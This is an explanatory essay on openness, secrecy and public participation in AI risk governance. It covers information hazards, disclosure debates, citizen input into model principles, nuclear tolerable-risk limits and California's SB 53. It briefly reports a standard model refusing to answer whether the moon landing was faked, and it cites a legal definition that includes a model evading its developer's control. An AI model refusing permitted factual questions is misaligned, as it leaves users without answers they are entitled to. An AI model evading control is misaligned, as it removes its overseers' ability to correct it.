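# Public scrutiny and secrecy in the governance of AI risk

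## Openness, secrecy and information hazards

Companies, legislatures and public agencies govern AI risk by deciding which AI systems developers may build, what tests those systems must pass, who may use them, and what happens when one causes harm. People who want these decisions to be democratic usually ask for open data, public deliberation and outside scrutiny of developers. Many of them come from civic technology, the field that builds digital tools for consulting and organising citizens. People who work on catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build biological weapons or attack computer networks, often want to keep some material secret, usually including the details of hazardous capabilities, some test results, and model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

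Most of the arguments for openness and for secrecy are older than AI. Political philosophers developed them in debates about state secrets, and security researchers did so in debates about software flaws.

### Three meanings of openness

Openness can mean access to a technology, knowledge about it, or a say in decisions about it. A person can have any one of these without the other two.

Someone who downloads a model's weights has access to the model, but the developer may have published nothing about its training data or safety tests. The downloader also wasn't consulted about whether to release it.

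In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-generating model, GPT-2, and said it would hold back the weights of the larger versions for a time because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts the episode. Anyone who followed the story knew roughly what the model could do and why the company was worried, but could neither run the larger versions nor influence the decision.

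People can also have a say in decisions about AI without having access to the systems or information about them. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that designs new ways of governing powerful technologies, planned a citizens' assembly on when companies should deploy language models. A member of such an assembly could vote on a deployment rule without having used the model or seen its test results. The vote would count, but much of the argument about secrecy is about how far such ignorance weakens a person's say.

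### Information hazards

The usual term for the worry about publication, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, because the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. False information also does plenty of damage, but the definition excludes it. Bostrom lists many kinds of information hazard, of which three matter most for AI.

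A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, or the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all a well-prepared team needs, and merely demonstrating that something works can encourage others to try. An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. Adversaries have to search through countless ways to do harm, and a document in which defenders rank their own worst weaknesses spares them much of that search.

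Redaction, the removal of passages from a document before publication, works fairly well against data hazards but much less well against idea hazards, because someone who reads a test report with every protocol blacked out still learns that the test succeeded. Secrecy can also make attention hazards worse. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers that someone tried to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

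Bostrom lists the ways in which information can harm but does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, so his list is not a case for suppression. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Sometimes the danger comes from partial information, and the remedy is to publish more. Labelling something an information hazard raises the question of what to do about it, and the answer depends on who gains more from publication.

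### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were answering that question with arguments borrowed from computer security. OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Its critics drew on the same field, arguing that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders need to study an attack to stop it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication of a software flaw by only about a month, whereas OpenAI had taken several months.

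These arguments are good ones in software. Whether they carry over depends, on Shevlane and Dafoe's account, on a handful of conditions. Publication tends to favour defenders when:

- attackers would probably get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from one another;
- attackers would struggle to apply what they read, because they lack the skills or resources it presupposes;
- defenders would otherwise have missed the problem;
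- publication brings more people to work on a solution;
- an effective solution exists;
- the solution can reach everyone who needs it quickly and cheaply.

Software flaws meet most of these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Other fields seem to meet fewer of them. Some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, so a paper that explains how to make a new virus may not help defenders protect anyone against it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive the master key of a building from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to physically replace the whole lock system, which was expensive.

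The risk of fake text is more like a flaw in physical locks than a flaw in software. Delaying disclosure by a month makes sense when a software patch is on its way, but readers do not receive updates that make them harder to fool. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably has weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security.

They add two points about attackers. The readers who gain most from a dangerous paper sit in a "Goldilocks zone": able enough to apply the result, and not able enough to have discovered it. Expert attackers do not need the paper and hopeless ones cannot use it. The other point concerns a common excuse, that some other group will soon publish the same result anyway. If every group reasons that way, the result comes out however dangerous it is, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to choose the decision they would want the whole field to adopt. (What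 attackers can already do without a release matters all the same, and debates over open models turn on it under the name of marginal risk.)

The framework deliberately covers only intentional misuse. It leaves out accidents and the wider benefits of publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe say include economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian control over science. A disclosure that helps attackers more than defenders could therefore still be worth making.

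A researcher can choose what to share, with whom and when, rather than publishing everything or nothing. In coordinated disclosure, the standard practice for software flaws, the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a set period or once the fix is out. In structured access, the developer lets people use or study a system through a channel it controls, for instance by answering their queries over the internet, without handing over the system itself. Users get some of the benefits of access, and the developer can still cut off users who abuse their access.

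### The case for public scrutiny

The best-known philosophical form of the demand for openness is a test for political conduct that Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an action that affects the rights of others is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the test need not ban all government secrecy, because it applies to the principle and leaves room for secrecy about particular acts. If police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the suspects would leave beforehand. But police can say openly that they carry out surprise raids, and the public can debate whether they should.

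Kant never specified how general a principle has to be, and almost any principle passes his publicity test if it is stated vaguely enough. A company could readily announce that it withholds test results that would help terrorists, but it would be less willing to announce that it withholds results that embarrass it, even though both statements might describe the same decision.

A more practical argument is that outsiders catch mistakes. The legal scholar Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argues that making software code public helps defenders more than hackers, since flaws in software are hard to hide and news of a flaw prompts programmers to repair it. Swire contrasts this with an army that publishes a map of its minefield and learns very little in return. AI safety testing involves both kinds of information. An outside statistician who reads how a developer designed its tests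 may well find an error the developer missed, but publishing a working toxin recipe that a model produced during testing would be much more like publishing the minefield map.

Secrecy also raises a question of consent. An engineered pandemic would kill people who had never used an AI model, and it seems reasonable that people exposed to such a risk should have some say in whether to accept it. Chinen (2009) observes in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* that an agreement made under coercion, or without relevant information that the other side withheld, involves no real assent. Chinen's hard case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government defended partly with classified intelligence about weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists. Americans debated those claims vigorously but could not check them, and the claims turned out to be wrong.

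The last argument is distrust of the people who keep the secrets. Bostrom, who does not oppose restriction in general, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and cites Arthur Kantrowitz's essay "The Weapon of Openness" on how insiders draw status and power from access to classified material. Exceptions to openness also tend to grow. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska describes how the British government refused to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings about the Iraq war, using a veto that the law reserved for "exceptional circumstances". The Information Commissioner replied that the most significant Cabinet meetings would by definition count as exceptional. Mokrosinska blames the reasoning behind such exceptions, because once a government may set a principle aside whenever a threat is grave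 enough, each new threat becomes an argument for lowering the threshold.

AI developers also have a financial motive for secrecy. Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes the "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains one's trade secrets. A company can therefore truthfully cite an information hazard when the danger is to its own profits.

### The transformative technology trilemma

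The participatory movement has its own account of the conflict. *Launching the Collective Intelligence Project*, by Siddarth, Huang and Wang, introduces their organisation and its whitepaper to effective altruists, many of whom work on catastrophic risk, and invites them to collaborate despite "productive worldview disagreements". The whitepaper describes a "transformative technology trilemma" between progress (advancing what the technology can do), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). The founders think existing camps assume that one of the three has to be given up.

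"Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety as companies race ahead, and the public takes part only as customers and investors. "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation, because a few trusted firms or states control the dangerous technology and mass surveillance keeps everyone else from it. "Shared stagnation" gives up progress through heavy regulation or outright halts, and loses useful things like new medicines. The Collective Intelligence Project proposes a fourth path, investing in better methods of collective decision-making until the trade-offs shrink. Its examples include citizens' assemblies and Pol.is, an online discussion tool that Taiwanese civic technologists used to find statements that people who otherwise disagreed could agree on. The organisation kept that aim in *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*, which describes its goal as ensuring that progress, participation and safety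 "don't have to trade off".

People who favour restricting hazardous information will recognise themselves in the description of authoritarian technocracy. The warning is partly fair, since a safety policy that only insiders can examine does sacrifice participation. But the trilemma concerns who has a say, and barely addresses what the participants may know. Pol.is, for example, can show where people agree about a question, but it can't inform them of a fact that is too dangerous to publish.

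### The case for restriction

A developer that withholds a file can still release it later, but it cannot take the file back once strangers have copied it. This is a reason to wait when the dangers are uncertain.

A single malicious reader may also be enough to cause deaths on a large scale. Suppose that one person in a million is willing and able to use some piece of knowledge to kill on that scale. If a million people chosen at random receive it, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is one in a million and n is a million, or about 63 per cent. With ten million recipients, it is a near certainty. The chance that a dangerous result is published rises in a similar way with the number of groups that hold it, because the least cautious group decides for all. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

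How much this proves depends on the numbers, and for most knowledge either p or the harm is too small to matter. Defenders can also benefit from a large readership, because one good reader who reports a flaw can protect everyone from many bad readers if the flaw can be fixed. This is why the existence of a fix counts for so much in Shevlane and Dafoe's list. Without a fix, even a million good readers may not make up for one bad one.

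Waiting also has risks. Bostrom stresses that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and a flaw kept secret may go unrepaired.

Safety researchers already disagreed about openness when Bostrom later applied this kind of analysis to AI research. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of letting a few people create human-level AI and choose its values. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished between a developer's openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

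Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. Over the longer term, openness about safety measures and a developer's goals still looks plausibly beneficial. Openness about source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities is more doubtful, because sharing them could tighten the race to build advanced AI. A developer that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months on safety checks and still finish first. If publishing its code and methods has cut that lead to two months, the same checks would let the rival finish first. Bostrom worries that winning might then become incompatible with any safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

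Whether openness is desirable also depends on whose welfare counts. Someone concerned mainly with people alive today has more reason to want the benefits of AI soon, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has more reason to accept delay for safety. Bostrom does not settle whether openness is better on balance, but his analysis gives reason not to treat it as a single quantity, since a developer could publish all its safety research and none of its model code.

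### Thompson's second-order publicity

The political theorist Dennis Thompson addressed the conflict in general terms in a 1999 article, "Democratic Secrecy". By Chinen's account, Thompson argues that democracy requires publicity, because citizens cannot hold leaders to account for policies they know nothing about. Yet some policies would work badly, or fail completely, if the government made them public. Thompson looked for a middle course between abandoning all such policies and abandoning accountability for them.

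Part of the answer is to keep the secret for a time and let the public judge the policy afterwards. But somebody still has to decide when to allow this temporary secrecy. Thompson therefore proposed second-order publicity, in which citizens and their representatives decide in public what may be kept secret, by whom and for how long. On this view, a secret is justified only if it promotes democratic discussion of the policy's merits, and only if the public and its representatives can deliberate about whether it does. For example, a legislature would not need to read the laboratory protocols from AI developers' biological tests to debate a rule that lets developers withhold those protocols for five years but requires them to publish everything else.

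The proposal rules out what theorists call deep secrets, whose existence the public does not suspect. It permits shallow secrets, where people know that something is being withheld but not what it is. Mokrosinska defends a similar position in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), arguing that citizens can authorise the rules under which officials act without knowing each decision, so they can also authorise officials to keep some decisions secret, within limits that the citizens set. The argument is about governments, which get their authority from voters, and an AI company has no such mandate. Even if a company makes good decisions about which test results are too dangerous to publish, the public has never agreed to let it decide by itself.

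A serious weakness of second-order publicity, which Thompson acknowledged, is that it settles the rule but cannot show whether anyone is applying it honestly. That is tolerable while mistakes can still come to light and be corrected. It fails when the controversial part of a policy is specific to the case, revealing that part would wreck the policy, and the effects are irreversible. A decision to release a model on the strength of secret test results could meet all three conditions, and declassification decades later would come too late to help. Even a general discussion can sometimes reveal the secret. For example, a public debate about whether to conceal an unsuspected method of attack would itself be an idea hazard.

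Thompson could suggest only that, in such cases, trusted representatives review the policy in private or the public debate it in general terms. Private review has well-known problems. Committee members from the governing party may prefer not to look too hard, and the committee sees only what those keeping the secret choose to hand over. Mokrosinska lists some partial remedies, including seats for the opposition, a chair that rotates between majority and minority (as in Germany's oversight of its intelligence services), and the power to compel evidence. Thompson himself judged that neither private review nor debate in general terms usually provides adequate accountability.

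## Public input into model behaviour and acceptable risk

The problem Thompson could not solve arises only when a decision depends on something secret, and many decisions about AI do not. Most people can say from ordinary experience whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument or give medical advice. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Taiwanese government have asked members of the public such questions. Far fewer people have been asked how much risk from AI they would accept, and the most useful precedent for asking them comes from nuclear power.

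### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles. The model writes pairs of responses to a prompt, an AI system judges which response fits a principle better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Anthropic's own staff had written the constitution in use in 2023, drawing on sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write one instead.

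They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey firm, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. The firm's tools did not let them match by race. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.

The instructions told participants that a team of AI researchers wanted rules for a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude and would use them to instruct it directly, and that voters would play "a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The researchers did not show participants how a model behaves under different rules, and later listed this as something to improve.

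Participants used a modified version of Pol.is. Each person read short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and voted to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, some of them deliberately contentious, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicate, nonsensical, abusive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a written principle cannot give a model the means to report anything.

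The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One with unanimous support in the first group and 20 per cent in the second scores only 0.2, even if the first group is much larger. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, and the resulting cut-off was 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

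*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the probabilities partly answers this, but it protects only groups that the software detects, so a 3 per cent minority scattered across both groups would barely change the score.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid.

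| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better response, with an existing Claude model's score fixed at zero. Raters slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with an especially large drop for disability. It also matched the opinions of every American political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give political opinions more often. It was more forthcoming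 on factual controversies. For example, it explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the standard model refused to answer.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. The experiment shows that the public's principles changed the model, but not that the model does what the public asked. The effect on Anthropic's product was small. According to TIME, the company added one principle from the process, about being considerate of and accessible to people with disabilities, to the rules for the live version of Claude.

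### OpenAI's grants and collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and could choose from a list of questions, such as how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes, when it may give medical or legal advice, and which kinds of content AI developers should restrict. OpenAI said the results would not be binding, at least for now.

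OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports on the work of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. Many of them found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that each had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike, even on vaccine information. Yet every session included a few people who opposed any restriction on which questions an assistant answers, and they strongly disliked the results of majority voting. OpenAI responded to the programme by setting up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

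That team's first large study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), concerned the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Participants, who did not read the Spec, each ranked four possible responses to between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

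Some of the 80 per cent agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec can be read in many ways, and that this training probably influenced the model's interpretation of it.

Researchers, with some help from a reasoning model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. It decided against allowing more tailored political content, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until after more research and product work.

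OpenAI's explanation was that participants had judged single responses without thinking about wider social effects. That is a fair reason to hesitate, but the missing information was not hazardous, so OpenAI could have explained mass political targeting to the participants and asked them again. It also did not check its final proposals with them.

OpenAI's staff still make the final decision about what goes into the Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, employees from several departments approve the final text, and public feedback is one input among several. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would be less likely to adopt the public's proposals about the Spec's higher-ranked rules. The rules meant to prevent catastrophic harm are among those that users and developers cannot override, so the public probably has least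 influence over the part of the document where mistakes would be most serious.

### Taiwan's alignment assembly

Taiwan's assembly, held online on 23 March 2024, gave participants far more material. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers, received 1,760 valid responses, and brought together 447 people in 44 small groups. They discussed how large online platforms should deal with false information, including deepfakes, realistic forgeries made with AI.

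Participants received a briefing booklet, reviewed by outside experts, with arguments for and against each proposal. They also watched two short videos. After discussion, each group put its two most important questions to a panel of scholars. Participants rated the policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event, and the ministry treated the ratings as non-binding advice.

Most proposals began with overwhelming support and lost a little of it after a few hours of discussion. Afterwards, 85.3 per cent agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2 per cent agreed that the government should, so many people evidently agreed with both. The largest change was in support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, which fell by 27.5 percentage points, to 55.6 per cent. This may be partly because scammers can study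 a published filter to get round it.

The group was less typical of Taiwan than its selection method suggests. Organisers matched it to the population by age, gender and region, but about 88 per cent of those who completed both surveys had a college degree, and 93 per cent used a computer or the internet at work. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which proposes a similar way of choosing the people whose preferences train a model, warns that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

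The assembly's effect on government policy is harder to establish. In April officials met large technology companies, which spoke positively about submitting their language models to Taiwan's new AI evaluation centre. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says that the assembly's ideas became law within two months and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent during 2025, a figure Tang attributes to official sources.

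The government moved quickly. The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The legislature passed the main law on 12 July, as Tseng and Yang report in *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*. Platforms covered by the law must verify who their advertisers are. But in its report on the assembly, the ministry says only that the participants' opinions correspond to the draft law. The assembly may well have helped the bill advance, but the order of events does not show that the law began there. It is also hard to separate the assembly's effect on scams from that of the law, the police and the platforms' own filters.

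### Do participants need hazardous information?

None of these organisers gave participants dangerous information, and participants didn't need any to answer questions such as whether a chatbot should work well for blind users. The same is true even of some principles about extreme risks. One principle in the public constitution is that the model should prefer the response that is less likely to threaten humanity, and participants could vote for that without secret knowledge.

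An instruction to choose the least dangerous response is hard to apply. If a student asks a chatbot how a virus evades the immune system, the instruction does not define where a textbook explanation ends and help with a weapon begins. That boundary depends on how much the model adds to what the student could find in a library, and the people who measure this cannot safely publish everything they learn.

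The public could still say how cautious the model should be. Refusing more questions about viruses frustrates honest students and may occasionally stop a murderer. Given rough numbers for each effect, people can weigh the two without knowing how to make a dangerous virus. None of the exercises asked for this kind of judgement. Participants in the Anthropic experiment voted on each principle separately, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, though they said these choices need much more human input. So the claim that public input needs no hazardous information is right about values, and also about many trade-offs if people have reason to believe the numbers.

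### Who sets the agenda

In all three cases the organisers chose the subject, and none of them asked whether a company should build or release a system. Anthropic's participants could write their own statements, but only about how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI limited its grants to model behaviour. Three of the four topics in Taiwan were about how large platforms should use AI, on the assumption that they would use it.

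*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI depends on who takes part at which stage and which design decisions are open to them, as well as on whose values go into the model. A harsher criticism is that public input exercises make companies look democratic while requiring little of them. OpenAI's own call for proposals listed "participation washing" among the things that can undermine a democratic process. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds clear evidence that the major companies have explored such methods but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted them.

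Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address public input into governance decisions, and that their work could do harm by distracting attention from it. OpenAI said it kept the scope of its grants narrow because a developer can change how a model behaves, compare the new version with the old one and see what difference the public's recommendation made. It described the grants as a complement to government regulation, and said that decisions to deploy the most powerful systems need strong public oversight.

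The Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders want to escape the trilemma between progress, participation and safety, defends starting small. Its *Building the Field of Democratic AI* argues that there were already plenty of calls to democratise AI but too few ways of acting on them, so the field should run concrete experiments now. At the same event, Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a broader concern, saying that people were promoting AI for schools, health care and public benefits on the assumption that it should take precedence over other approaches.

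Starting small was reasonable in 2023, when hardly anyone knew whether a model could learn from public input. It is less convincing as a reply now, because the companies have shown that they can collect and use the public's views, and they have kept the final say even over tone and political content.

One argument against putting release decisions to a public vote is that they depend on specialised evidence. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that anyone who defends democratic methods by their results has to show that people would be better off than if experts decided. That would be hard to show for a judgement about whether a model helps with biological weapons. But the experts with the most evidence usually work for the company that wants to sell the model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening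 on openness and AI safety, observes that institutional incentives often conflict with safety goals, which makes outside input essential for accountability. If the public should not run the tests and the company should not judge its own results, someone else has to set the standard.

### Sizewell B and tolerable risk

In an early experiment in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, working with OpenAI, asked members of the American public which risks from AI concerned them most. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports that the ranked list was meant to inform OpenAI's model tests and release criteria. Such a ranking shows which dangers people want examined first, but not how much of any danger they would accept. Saffron Huang, one of the project's founders, thought that the public's worries should count but that experts know what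 it is plausible to test for. The project's founders later helped the UK's AI Safety Institute set up a way for the public to comment on which risks it should test for.

British regulators have asked the public whether to build a nuclear power station at all, the kind of question that the AI exercises left out. In January 1983 a public inquiry opened into a plan by the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned electricity company, to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, the planning lawyer in charge, heard evidence on 340 days over more than two years. Objectors could question the board's engineers about how likely an accident was, but they had to do so at their own expense because the government refused to fund them.

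Layfield recommended approval, and the government gave its consent in March 1987. But he thought the public had too little information to understand how regulators decided what was safe enough. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on the levels of risk it would tolerate. The regulator published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* for comment in 1988 and issued a revised version in 1992.

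The document distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit, and are confident that someone is keeping it under control. The main figures are for one person's chance of being killed in a given year:

| Annual risk of death | What the regulator proposed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers in general should have to bear |
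| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should have to bear from any large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable, with no need for detailed further work |

If a risk falls between the upper limits and the lowest figure, the operator has to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

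People can argue about these figures without understanding reactors. One in 10,000 was roughly the yearly chance of dying on Britain's roads at the time, and someone might well think that too high for a danger they never chose. The figures also would not help a saboteur. Details of how guards and barriers protect nuclear sites stayed secret, under a rule that Parliament had made openly. A 1982 Act required planning inquiries to take evidence in public, but let a minister close a session if disclosure would endanger national security or the security of a site. A public rule about secrecy like this one is close to what Thompson meant by second-order publicity.

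The regulator published its limits a year after the government approved Sizewell B, so the consultation came too late to affect the plant that prompted it.

### What would carry over to AI

The procedure would be fairly easy to apply to AI. A public body that does not sell AI could propose limits, explain them in plain language, invite objections and publish a revised version. The duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable might also apply, since a regulator can often tell that a cheap safeguard is worth having without knowing the exact probability of disaster.

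Numerical risk limits are harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components, many of which have long records in use. Even so, their estimates are uncertain. The explosion at Chernobyl happened after the Sizewell hearings had ended and before Layfield's report came out. AI developers have no comparable records for catastrophes, and they replace their models every few months. Much of the danger also comes from people who would misuse a model on purpose, which can't be predicted from failure rates. If one competent expert puts the annual risk from a system at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, a regulator can't tell whether the system meets a legal limit of 1 in 10,000, and the developer would naturally prefer the lower estimate.

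Limits on individual risk can also hide the size of a disaster. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that killed one person in a hundred. Each person's annual risk of dying this way would be 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which meets the benchmark for a new nuclear station. But in a country of 68 million people, the pandemic would kill 680,000. The British regulator knew of this problem and discussed the risk of large accidents separately, but with AI, people worry mostly about very large accidents.

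One way to work around the missing probabilities is to set limits on things that testers can observe, such as whether a model gives a novice serious help with a pathogen. AI companies already do something like this in their published safety frameworks. The public could debate which abilities should trigger which safeguards, who should have to prove their case when experts disagree, and how large a benefit would justify a small chance of mass death. Those debates don't require a laboratory protocol, but deciding whether a particular model has crossed a limit might well require one, and the public would depend on whoever ran the test for that decision.

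### Whom Americans trust to decide

Few Americans want AI companies to be the ones who decide. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over. The polling firm YouGov conducted it online between 1 November and 11 December 2025, set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity within each state, and weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of sampling error is 0.6 percentage points nationally and up to 9.1 points in the smallest state samples. It does not account for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't, which could matter because some of OpenAI's grant teams had found online recruits unusually optimistic about AI.

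In the survey, which an AI company published, 15 per cent of respondents said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The figure was 19 per cent for state and local government, 20 per cent each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43 per cent for independent experts. The totals include people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question, so not all of the other 85 per cent expressed distrust of AI companies.

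Although trust in government was low, 71 per cent of respondents said that it should take part in developing and regulating AI, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans. When asked to choose the three things that would best ensure that AI serves humanity, respondents picked legal liability for companies that cause harm (47 per cent), putting safety before growth (44 per cent), independent watchdogs with real power (29 per cent) and slowing development for safety (27 per cent).

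People who used AI every day, both at work and at home, trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did. They were also less inclined to slow development, but 74 per cent wanted the government involved, a slightly higher share than in the population as a whole.

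## Safety disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Governments have so far regulated the most advanced AI models mainly by making companies disclose more about them. California adopted this approach as a compromise after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that took effect in January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch".

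SB 53 and the European Union's rules both divide safety information between the public and a government office, but they differ in which information goes to each.

### What SB 53 makes public

California's enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million.

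The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. In effect, it counts only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do.

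A large developer has to publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it also has to publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law requires only summaries of these assessments, so a company can comply without publishing its test questions.

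| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Yearly review; any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new model | The public | At or before release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
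| Anonymised, aggregated report on incidents | Legislature and governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |

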